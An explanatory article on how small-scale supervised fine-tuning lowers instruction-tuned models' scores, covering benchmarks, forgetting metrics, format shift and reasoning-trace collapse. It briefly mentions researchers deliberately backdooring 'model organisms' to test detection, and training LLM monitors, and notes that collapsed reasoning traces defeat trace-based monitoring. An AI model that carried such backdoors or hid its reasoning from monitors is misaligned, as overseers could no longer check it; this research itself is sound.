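# Capability loss from small-scale supervised fine-tuning of instruction-tuned language models

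## What is small-scale fine-tuning, and what does it mean for a model to lose a capability?

Capability loss is an unintended decline, after further training, in abilities that a language model already had. For example, a developer might train a finished chat model on a few thousand examples of one task, such as choosing the right software tool for a request. The model improves at that task but may get worse at mathematics, science questions or following instructions, none of which were in the training examples. The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Small-scale fine-tuning uses hundreds to tens of thousands of examples.

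### How a chat model comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train it in stages. During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of web pages, code and scientific writing, and acquires most of its knowledge. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a pretraining total of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba that researchers often use to study capability loss.

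A pretrained model continues text rather than answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced more story assignments. They addressed this in three steps, which led to the InstructGPT models. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers, many written by hired contractors. This step is instruction tuning, a form of SFT. Next, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the first model writes answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

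Developers have since introduced more recipes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model that goes through SFT, then tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL that rewards outcomes a program can check, such as a correct mathematical result. For the flagship of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers train five copies with RL in different domains, merge them into one model, and fill the remaining gaps with a last round of SFT. Each recipe produces an instruction-tuned model, which is the starting point for small-scale fine-tuning.

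The fine-tuning sets discussed here are tiny even compared with the data used for instruction tuning and later training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3 model and 45 billion from the start of instruction tuning onward, less than one per cent as many. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used 2,674 chemistry questions, 4,046 examples of tool use and 1,501 questions from the American bar examination. At a guess of 500 tokens per example, the chemistry set has 1.3 million tokens, less than one thirty-thousandth of Olmo's 45 billion.

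People fine-tune models this way for two broad reasons. Companies want a model that specialises in their field. For example, *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) adapted existing chat models to legal and medical work with 60,000 examples per field, half of them general. Safety researchers want to put a particular behaviour into a model. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) distinguishes researchers who teach a model to follow a safety specification from those who build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden backdoor, to check whether tests can detect it. Others install a trivial habit, like putting every final answer in a box, because it takes little compute to train and is easy to measure.

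### What the training does

SFT adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For one training example the loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the target tokens:

loss = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the given answer, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each of these tokens based on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares this with the pretraining objective. The two are the same sum, except that pretraining sums over every token of a text and SFT sums only over the answer's tokens.

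Suppose a developer wants a chatty Australian assistant, and one training example answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with three tokens, "Canberra", a comma and "mate". Before training, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, which are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so it is about 3.22. After some training, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.31.

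About 70 per cent of the original loss came from "mate", the one token that the model was unlikely to write. The correction is also strongest for that token and weak for tokens the model already expected. The slope of −log p with respect to the model's raw score for the target token is p − 1, so the upward pull on that score is 0.9 for "mate" and only 0.2 for "Canberra". The loss measures only the training examples, so it does not rise if the easiest way to make "mate" probable also disrupts the model's long division.

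Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. In each step, the computer takes a group of examples, works out which direction to move each weight, and moves it. The batch size is the number of examples in the group, and the learning rate scales the size of the move. An epoch is one pass through the whole data set. Joshi and colleagues ran their chemistry training for two epochs, which works out to about 334 steps at a batch size of 16 and about 84 at a batch size of 64. They tried learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. The process described here is full fine-tuning, in which any weight can change. A popular alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

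### Who wrote the answers

In RL, the model trains on text it has just written. Researchers call such data on-policy, where the "policy" is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. Strictly, on-policy data are answers sampled from the model in its current state with its normal prompt, and all other data are off-policy. Ordinary SFT is off-policy because the answers are fixed before training starts. In the example above, the model learns what to write after "Canberra" even if its own answer would have started with "The capital is".

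Training data are on-model if the same model generated them before the training, and off-model if they came from a different model or a person. This distinction is separate from the one between on-policy and off-policy training, but the two are easy to confuse because training on a stronger model's answers is both off-policy and off-model.

An experiment in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* separates off-policy data from off-model data. The experimenters used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell each model to talk like a pirate. They then trained the model on its pirate answers under a normal system prompt. These answers are off-policy because the model would not write like that under its normal prompt, but they are still on-model because the model wrote them. The training did little or no damage to test scores, apart from a drop in instruction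 following, where the test directly penalises some features of pirate talk. De la Fuente and Conmy chose the word "off-model" for a similar reason. They had a model rewrite another model's answers, and training on these rewrites left the model's abilities in place even though the rewrites would generally count as off-policy.

### The tests and the two deltas

To find a loss, researchers run the same tests before and after training. Six of them recur in this literature:

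- MMLU: 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, a test of general knowledge.
- MMLU-Pro: a harder successor with up to ten answer options per question and more need for reasoning.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- IFEval: 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- GSM8K: school arithmetic in the form of word problems that take several steps.
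- MATH: competition problems, 5,000 in the test set, on which the scorer compares the final answer with the correct one.

None of these benchmarks is new, and good open models score close to the maximum on some. Ettinger and colleagues list Qwen3-32B at 95.4 per cent on MATH, 88.8 on MMLU, 86.5 on IFEval and 67.3 on GPQA. The benchmarks can still measure losses, since high scores have plenty of room to drop. The form of the answer matters more, because MMLU needs only a single letter while MATH usually takes a long chain of reasoning. A change in how a model reasons can therefore sharply lower its MATH score without affecting its MMLU score.

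Joshi and colleagues reduce the before-and-after comparison to two numbers. The learning delta is accuracy on the new task after training minus accuracy on it before. The retention delta is the same difference averaged over a set of old tasks, so a negative value means a loss. In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older Qwen model with seven billion weights, on tool use. Accuracy on the new task rose from 41.24 to 67.35 per cent, a learning delta of +26.11 points. The average over six older abilities fell from 64.97 to 54.26, a retention delta of −10.71. This average can mislead, because the score fell by 33 points on IFEval but by little more than one on MMLU.

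How far a score must fall to count as a loss is a convention. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, count a change as degradation only if the target task improves and general performance falls by more than a set tolerance. Thede and colleagues measure the fall relative to the starting score and grade it from "minor" (1 to 5 per cent) to "catastrophic" (over 20 per cent). The tool-use run above, with a relative fall of about 16 per cent, would be "major". Thede and colleagues also use "forgetting" for any drift that makes a model worse to use, including changes in how wordy it is. That definition is too broad for working out causes, so it is clearer to call any measured fall a capability loss and keep "forgetting" for the part caused by changes inside the model rather than by how a scorer reads its answers.

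Concern about capability loss is much older than chat models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that add one to a digit, and then the 17 that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five trials of the second, to 1 per cent after five more, and to none by the fifteenth. People who learn two conflicting word lists forget the first one gradually, and this contrast gave "catastrophic forgetting" its name. French also reports that in domains with a lot of regular structure, the effect disappeared once a network had pretrained on random samples from the domain, which was an early hint that it is avoidable. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues described a related problem, the "alignment tax", in which a model loses ability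 when it is trained to behave as its users intend. Their models had become worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. This happened in the reinforcement learning stage, so it is not direct evidence about supervised fine-tuning, and mixing pretraining text into that stage reversed most of the loss.

### Four readings of a lower score

A model's score can drop after fine-tuning for four reasons, and several can contribute to the same drop. The drop alone is therefore not enough to determine what happened to the model.

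A drop in a benchmark score may be noise. The tool-use test of Joshi and colleagues has 97 questions, so a single question moves the score by about one point. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a model with a true accuracy of 67 per cent has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a four-point drop between two single runs is weak evidence of a lost capability. The corresponding error for MMLU is about 0.4 points. Training also adds random variation, so Joshi and colleagues repeated each setting with three random seeds.

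A model can also lose marks when its answer is correct but the scorer cannot read it. A program that looks for a boxed number, for example, gives no credit for "twelve" written in a sentence. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. With one training recipe, 12 per cent of responses lacked the answer line that the prompt asked for; with another, 33 to 40 per cent did. One model scored 74.6 per cent in mathematics over all questions and 92.2 per cent over those where it had supplied the line. The second figure probably overstates the model's ability, since the questions it finishes in the right format are likely to be easier. Still, much of the apparent deficit was due to format. Reporting the parse rate, the share of questions with a readable answer, makes this kind of loss visible, and Thede and colleagues score it as a separate ability.

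In the third case, the ability survives but is harder to elicit. Fine-tuning can leave a model with a habit, such as answering immediately without any working, that prevents it from using the ability. One can test for this by trying something too slight to teach the ability again, such as a different prompt or a short training run on unrelated material, and checking whether the score recovers. French describes an early version of this test for small networks, Hetherington and Seidenberg's "savings" measure, which is how long a network takes to relearn what it seems to have lost. Networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly.

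However, later work found forgetting that was not shallow in this sense. The remaining reading applies to those cases: training has destroyed the ability, and the model would have to learn it again from the start. The evidence for destruction is an absence of savings, meaning that relearning takes about as long as the original learning did. Destruction is harder to establish than the other three readings because a prompt that nobody has tried might still bring the ability back.

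## How large is the loss, and which abilities suffer?

Small-scale SFT can leave a model's test scores unchanged or lower some of them by more than 30 points. Both often happen to the same model, because the size of the loss depends heavily on the test. The figures are raw score differences and do not separate the four possible causes of a drop.

### The measured range

The clearest case of no capability loss is a classifier. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B on 42,000 conversations to judge whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They computed the training loss on one token per example, the 1 or 0 of the verdict, and mixed in no general instruction data. Scores on IFEval and MMLU-Pro moved by no more than 0.2 points. However, this kind of training made the model worse at following instructions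 in one narrow situation that IFEval does not cover. When the researchers showed a trained model similar conversations but asked whether the user was French, it kept answering yes for the types of harm it had seen in training. Before training, it would have answered correctly.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, also report no degradation. They fine-tuned two three-billion-parameter models on about 22 million tokens of material from 6,636 biology papers, to make them rate biological solutions to engineering problems more highly. For one of the two, most of the training data was plain article text, so its training was closer to continued pretraining than to SFT. Their general tests were MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and ARC (school science). All three are multiple-choice, and other studies have found large losses that barely show up on such tests.

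For each of three tasks, Joshi and colleagues picked the training settings with the best sum of new learning and retained ability. With those settings, the average score over nine older abilities fell by 1.4 points after chemistry training, 2.8 after tool-use training and 9.9 after training on bar-examination questions. The settings matter a great deal. The tool-use model lost 7 points on IFEval with the chosen settings, while the 33-point loss described earlier came from a higher learning rate and larger batches.

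Fine-tuning on fewer than a thousand examples can also do damage. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models for ten epochs on LIMO, a set of 817 worked mathematics solutions, and compared their scores in the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro before and after. Llama-3-8B got worse in all 14, by amounts from 0.1 in business to 12.0 in engineering. Engineering was also the worst subject for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, though each of these models held steady or improved in two subjects. The average fall across all subjects was much smaller than the fall in engineering, at about 3 for Qwen, 2.7 for Llama and 1.5 for Gemma. The paper labels these changes as percentages, but they are probably percentage points, because it reports Qwen's rise from 74.7 to 81.3 on a separate mathematics test as +6.6. If they are relative changes, the losses in points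 are smaller. Qwen gained those 6.6 points while its score on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro fell by 2.9, so a simple loss of mathematical ability cannot explain both results.

The most dramatic reported loss is also the least reliable. Mai (2025), in *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and reports that its GSM8K score fell from 33.5 to 3.7 per cent. Mai describes the starting model as pretrained only, but 33.5 per cent would be surprisingly high for such a model of this size and looks more like the instruction-tuned version's score. If the first score came from one version and the fine-tuning started from the other, the difference is not a loss from fine-tuning. Mai also reports a 13-point fall in the computer science part of MMLU, but that part has only 100 questions, and the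 fall is less than two standard errors.

The table lists these results in per cent. For Joshi and colleagues it uses the settings that best balanced learning and retention.

| Study | Model | Training data | Examples | Multiple-choice tests | Free-form tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and Roger | Qwen3-8B | Cyber-harm classification | 42,000 | MMLU-Pro 59.5 → 59.6 | IFEval 85.4 → 85.6 |
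| Joshi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry questions | 2,674 | MMLU 71.8 → 71.5 | IFEval 73.3 → 64.2; MATH 72.3 → 70.2; code 60.1 → 65.9 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | 4,046 | MMLU 71.8 → 71.5 | IFEval 73.3 → 65.8; MATH 72.3 → 69.4; code 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Bar examination | 1,501 | MMLU 71.8 → 71.6 | IFEval 73.3 → 50.4; MATH 72.3 → 52.9; code 60.1 → 45.4 |
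| Joshi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | Bar examination | 1,501 | MMLU 78.9 → 78.7 | IFEval 70.4 → 68.2; MATH 76.2 → 56.6; code 63.9 → 70.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | LIMO mathematics | 817 | MMLU-Pro engineering −12.0 (change only) | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | LIMO mathematics | 817 | MMLU-Pro engineering −9.8 (change only) | Mathematics, the trained skill, 74.7 → 81.3 |
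| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | LIMO mathematics | 817 | MMLU-Pro engineering −9.3 (change only) | none |
| Mai | Llama 3.2 1B | General instructions | 2,000 | MMLU computer science 47.0 → 34.0; HellaSwag 60.8 → 61.2 | GSM8K 33.5 → 3.7 |

Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which subjects would suffer before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to a single concept. They put two worked LIMO solutions into the prompt, noted the 100 features that changed most, and measured how strongly examples from each subject affected those features. For the three models, this score correlated with the size of the change in a subject at 0.77 to 0.81. However, they used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation.

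### Counting questions instead of averaging

A model's average score can stay the same while the model changes a great deal, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compare models question by question. They define forgetting as the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and "backward transfer" as the share whose answers go from wrong to right. They reason that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

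On multiple-choice tests, some of these switches are only lucky guesses that ran out of luck. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. If accuracy is a before training and b afterwards, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is:

chance forgetting = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

The corrected rate is the raw rate minus the product of two factors, with a minimum of zero. The first factor estimates the lucky guesses before training. With four options, a guesser gives on average three wrong answers for every right one, so the number of lucky guesses is about a third of the number of wrong answers. The second factor is the share of questions the model gets wrong after training.

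Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 100 questions go from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right. The average score does not change, while raw forgetting is 10 per cent. The 300 wrong answers before training imply that about 100 of the right answers were lucky guesses, and 30 per cent of those, or 30 questions, should turn wrong by chance. Corrected forgetting is therefore 7 per cent.

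The correction does not remove all the noise. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so a model that gives two options similar probabilities can switch between them from one run to the next without any training. This noise would make forgetting look larger than it is, so it does not undermine a finding of little forgetting.

One study measured forgetting in almost 30 pairs of models, before and after some stage of training, on 12 benchmarks with about 100 subdivisions. The pairs relevant to small-scale SFT are Qwen chat models that other developers had fine-tuned on LIMO or on s1.1, a similar set of about a thousand reasoning examples. These models forgot little in any category and gained little except in free-form mathematics, where the gains were large. Results for larger data sets varied more. Models trained on a large but narrow set of programming problems showed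 consistently high forgetting, while models trained on a broader mix mostly showed low to moderate forgetting. Part of the programming models' measured forgetting came from answers in the wrong format, such as a number where the test asked for an option letter.

The low forgetting that Harmon and colleagues report is largely compatible with the losses that Zhang and colleagues found with the same LIMO data. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting "low" when it affects fewer than 10 per cent of questions, so an average fall of three points would still count as low. They also group the subdivisions into nine broad categories, where a sharp fall in one subject such as engineering can go unnoticed. They tested models that their developers had chosen to publish, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their own, with settings that may have been harsher. "Low forgetting" in this study therefore rules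 out a collapse, but not losses that would matter in a careful before-and-after comparison.

### Knowledge, habits and reliability

Thede and colleagues examined a wider range of abilities in their legal and medical models. Each field's training set had 60,000 examples, half of them general, making it slightly larger than small-scale. Their framework, CapTrack, sorts 28 existing benchmarks into three groups. "CAN" covers what a model can do with a good prompt, such as recalling facts or solving problems. "WILL" covers what it does by default, such as how long its answers are and when it refuses. "HOW" covers how reliably it carries out a task, such as whether it keeps to a format or keeps track of a conversation over several turns. Their percentages are relative to the starting score, so a 10 per cent loss from a score of 60 means 6 points.

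The advantage of this separation is clearest in Qwen3-Next, one of the largest models tested, with 80 billion weights. After legal training, the two standard benchmarks alone would have shown a small improvement, with scores 0.4 per cent higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 per cent higher on IFEval. But the model scored 16.4 per cent lower on tests in other languages.

Across the models, SFT changed default habits the most. The next table shows the average relative changes for each model family after SFT on the legal data. Coverage is how much of the relevant information an answer includes, and formatting is the use of features such as bullet points and tables.

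| Ability or habit | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Answer length | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Shorter answers are not necessarily worse, and many users would welcome fewer bullet points. Some of the other changes are also open to interpretation. Gemma models became 54.9 per cent less likely to attempt requests that lacked necessary information. Thede and colleagues count this as a loss, although declining such a request can be sensible. The fall in coverage is more clearly a loss, because answers left out things the user needed.

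Among the abilities in the strict sense, performance in other languages suffered the most, with a loss of up to 29.4 per cent for Llama. Performance on knowledge and skills fell by 4.3 per cent for Llama and 11.3 per cent for Gemma, and stayed stable for Qwen. This category includes factual questions, but most of its decline came from mathematics and programming. Reading comprehension hardly changed in any model family.

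### Writing an answer is more fragile than choosing one

Mathematics, programming and instruction following all require the model to write its answer. Joshi and colleagues tested directly whether such tasks suffer more by dividing their nine older abilities into two groups. Four use multiple-choice tests, where the score depends only on which of the given options the model prefers: MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (choosing the true answer over popular misconceptions). The other five require free-form text: IFEval, MATH, programming, and two safety tests in which a second model judges the responses to harmful or manipulative prompts.

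At the highest learning rate, the free-form group lost 20 to 49 points and the multiple-choice group lost 3 to 8. These ranges cover all three training tasks, and both ordinary SFT and an on-policy alternative. The gap persists with the best-balanced settings. After bar-examination training, the five free-form scores of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 16 points on average. The four multiple-choice scores fell by an average of 2.4 points, nearly all of it on TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell by only 0.2. A researcher who had run only MMLU would have missed losses of 15 points in programming, 19 in mathematics and 23 in instruction following.

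Long answers suffer more partly because errors compound across steps. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99.5 per cent of the time, the whole solution is correct 78 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that falls to 61 per cent, while accuracy on a single-step question falls by only half a percentage point. Models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the true effect is probably milder.

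Multiple-choice tests are also less sensitive because of their format. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so a model that starts at 72 per cent loses only 47 points if it falls to the level of guessing, while its MATH score can fall to nearly zero. A model loses a mark only when it gives a wrong option a higher probability than the right one, so fine-tuning can greatly reduce its confidence in a correct answer without changing the score.

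However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of answer form, because one group covers mathematics and programming and the other covers general knowledge and common sense. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms, which would help distinguish lost knowledge from difficulty in producing it. The pattern also has exceptions in both directions. The score on TruthfulQA, which is multiple-choice, fell by nearly 9 points after bar-examination training, and the programming score rose by almost 6 points after chemistry training.

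The loss seems to depend on whether the model has to reason in writing, even if it picks an option at the end. The test on which Zhang and colleagues found losses, MMLU-Pro, is multiple-choice, but researchers usually let the model work through each question first. Llama and Qwen lost the most in engineering, followed by physics and chemistry, where many questions need a calculation, while their history and psychology scores hardly changed. Gemma fits this explanation less well, since it lost only about half a point in physics and in chemistry.

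MMLU still has some use as a warning, because Joshi and colleagues found that most of the older abilities rose and fell together across different settings. The changes differ in size, however. In the tool-use run with the 33-point loss on IFEval, MMLU fell by only 1.3 points, so even a slight fall on MMLU is a reason to run a free-form test.

### Model size and number of examples

Larger models do not reliably lose less capability. Harmon and colleagues found slightly less forgetting in larger models after training on small reasoning datasets. Thede and colleagues tested models with 4 to 80 billion weights and found no consistent relationship overall between size and loss. However, smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and losses in mathematics occurred mostly in small and medium models.

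Joshi and colleagues offer two closer comparisons of model size. After bar-examination training, the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost almost the same amount on MATH, 19.4 and 19.6 points. On IFEval, however, the larger model lost only 2 points, compared with 23 for the smaller one. The larger model also improved at programming. Size may not fully explain these differences, because the best-balanced learning rates for the two models differ slightly. Joshi and colleagues also trained two Llama models to answer MMLU questions. With aggressive settings, the average score on other abilities fell by 24 points for the 1-billion-parameter model and by 33 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The relative losses were close, at 55 and 59 per cent, because the larger model started from a higher score. With gentler settings, the smaller model lost 2.7 points and the larger one lost nothing.

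Model family may matter more than model size. Thede and colleagues found that Qwen models changed far less than Llama and Gemma models on most measures, though not in other languages. But they used the same training configuration for every model, and it may have suited Qwen better.

The number of examples poorly predicts the loss. Martin and Roger saw no loss after 42,000 examples, while Zhang and colleagues saw falls in nearly every subject after 817. Examples differ enormously in how many tokens the model learns from. Martin and Roger's classifier learned from one token per example, or 42,000 tokens per pass through the data. At a guess of 5,000 tokens per LIMO solution, Zhang and colleagues' ten passes through 817 solutions come to about 41 million tokens, roughly a thousand times as many. This comparison doesn't show that token count determines the loss, because the content of the data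 differs too. The bar-examination set of Joshi and colleagues has fewer examples than their chemistry or tool-use set, but it did the most damage.

A shorter run does not necessarily prevent a large loss. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use with a high learning rate, the severe loss began early in the second stage. They conclude that overtraining was not the main problem and that fewer epochs would not have prevented the loss.

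## When is a lower score only a change in how the model answers?

Fine-tuning examples teach a model both content and form, such as the length of an answer, its layout or whether it shows reasoning. If every training answer is a single label, the model learns which label fits which prompt, and it also learns to answer with a single label. Format shift occurs when the model carries that form over to tasks that need a different one. For example, a model trained to sort e-mails might give a one-word answer to a mathematics problem that it could have solved by writing out its working.

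### How a form carries over

The gradient of the loss explains why models tend to learn the answer format before the task. Suppose a model is trained to answer "True" or "False", and each is correct for half of the examples. The model usually opens with a full sentence, so it initially gives each word a probability of 0.005. A "True" example raises the logit of "True" in proportion to 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, while a "False" example lowers it in proportion to only 0.005. On average, both words become more likely at the expense of every other opening. Once each has a probability of 0.5, these effects are +0.5 and −0.5 and cancel out, so the loss can fall further only if the model uses differences between the prompts, which is the actual task. The training loss does not rise if the model also starts to open with "True" on other tasks.

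Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, called this effect "format specialization". They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual pretrained model with 13 billion weights, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave it trivia questions, with one worked example in each prompt to show the expected format. After 300 training steps, 90 per cent of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers to over 99 per cent of requests to translate English into German.

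One experiment tested whether the model learns form first by shuffling the labels in the training data, which keeps the form but removes the content. At the start of training, the real and shuffled data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and the model was answering nearly all the trivia questions with "True" or "False".

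In their remedy, ProMoT, they first freeze the model and train only a "soft prompt", a short series of adjustable numbers placed before the input, which picks up most of the form. They then freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it in place. For other tasks, they remove the soft prompt. In one example, when asked to summarize a report on the Italian Grand Prix, the ordinary fine-tuned model answered "True", while the ProMoT model answered that Lewis Hamilton had won the race. The ProMoT model lost much less on other tasks and did about as well on the trained one. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from form. Wang and colleagues call format specialization one important cause of the loss.

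mT5 had no instruction tuning, and a chat model may be better at keeping a form where it belongs. De la Fuente and Conmy trained the chat model Qwen3-4B on 150 mathematics problems with the final answer in a box. It then boxed only about 10 per cent of its answers to other kinds of question. The habit spread when every training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, which raised the figure to 94.5 per cent.

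Training on very short answers need not do much damage either. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 16,000 survey questions whose answers were single numbers from 1 to 6. They made ten versions of each model, each with lower ratings for a different human value, such as security or achievement. Averaged over the ten versions, MMLU fell by 1.3 to 2.3 points and GSM8K by 0.2 to 2.0. One likely reason the losses were small is that the survey prompts asked for a single integer and nothing else, so the models could learn to answer briefly in response to that request. mT5's training had no such instruction. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied only the instruction.

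### When the visible reasoning disappears

Many recent models write out their working in a marked block, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data has no such block. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied how training on data without traces affects four reasoning models with seven or eight billion weights. They trained each model with LoRA for three epochs on 2,674 chemistry questions, apparently the same set that Joshi and colleagues used. The answers contained an explanation but no trace. Every 100 training steps, they tested the models on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and a programming benchmark.

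They count a trace as valid if it is complete, not empty and separable from the final answer. They class all others as empty, missing or truncated. A trace is truncated if the model began to reason but never closed the block. They also report accuracy on only the responses with a valid trace.

A developer who trains a reasoning model on such data can put an empty reasoning block where the trace would be or leave the block out. The default in the formatting software often determines this, and it can matter a great deal. The table shows GSM8K results in per cent. "Masked" means that the empty block is in the text but does not count towards the loss.

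| Model | Training format | Accuracy | Valid traces | Accuracy with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 95.3 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Empty block (default) | 79.5 | 60.2 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | No block | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Masked | 96.5 | 99.8 | 96.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Before training | 96.5 | 99.6 | 96.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty block | 74.8 | 79.7 | 93.9 |
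| Olmo-3-7B | No block (default) | 41.4 | 44.9 | 92.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Masked | 64.8 | 69.3 | 93.5 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Before training | 85.9 | 93.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty block | 70.1 | 100.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama-R1-8B | No block (default) | 69.9 | 58.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Masked | 71.7 | 100.0 | 71.7 |

After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B lost 16 points in school arithmetic with its default format, which includes an empty thinking block, and lost nothing without the block. Olmo-3-7B also did worse with its default format, which omits the block. The fourth model, Nemotron-7B, kept almost all its reasoning traces on GSM8K and lost about two points at most with either format.

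Twist and colleagues suggest that such models may only be failing to reason before they answer, rather than getting worse at the task. For Qwen3-8B, unfinished responses probably explain more of the loss than skipped reasoning does. After training with the empty block, about 22 per cent of its GSM8K responses had an empty trace and 18 per cent a truncated one. If the truncated responses earned no marks, those with an empty trace must have been right about 93 per cent of the time for the total to reach 79.5. Olmo-3-7B's results support that assumption, since the 44.9 per cent of its responses with valid traces were 92.2 per cent accurate, which accounts for its whole score of 41.4. In one run of that model, 55 per cent of responses were truncated but only 0.4 per cent had reached the length limit, and the other truncated responses stopped in the middle of their reasoning.

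The format explanation doesn't fit Llama-R1-8B. After training with the empty block, the model wrote a valid reasoning trace for every GSM8K question and still lost almost 16 points, so the loss was not caused by missing reasoning.

On the chemistry questions themselves, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 28.9 to 54.1 per cent, while its share of valid reasoning traces fell from 73 per cent to zero. An evaluation of final answers alone would have shown only the improvement. A safety researcher who planned to monitor the model by reading its reasoning would have had no valid traces to use.

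Masking works because training no longer rewards the model for writing an empty block. The block's tokens stay in the text as context, but their log-probabilities are left out of the loss. For Qwen3-8B, this fully restored the GSM8K score and kept 81 per cent of the chemistry traces valid, but chemistry accuracy reached only 42.8 per cent, 11 points lower than with ordinary training. Masking helped Olmo-3-7B only partly. Twist and colleagues also tried having OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write reasoning for the training answers. That preserved Qwen3-8B's traces almost perfectly, but Olmo-3-7B's GSM8K score fell to 21.1 per cent, its worst result.

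### Wrong templates

A model can fail in the same way without any fine-tuning if the test uses the wrong chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin. Developers use one template throughout instruction tuning, so a prompt without it is unlike the prompts the model was tuned on.

*Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) reports that the standard set-up of lm-evaluation-harness, a popular test program, applied no chat template, even to chat models. Without one, Microsoft's Phi-4 tended to return nothing, and the program failed to parse over 90 per cent of its GPQA answers. The failure rate was above 40 per cent for Gemma2-9B and above 30 per cent for Llama3.1-8B, but only 2 to 5 per cent for the Qwen models. Using the right template for each model and parsing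 the answers more carefully brought the rate below 10 per cent for most models.

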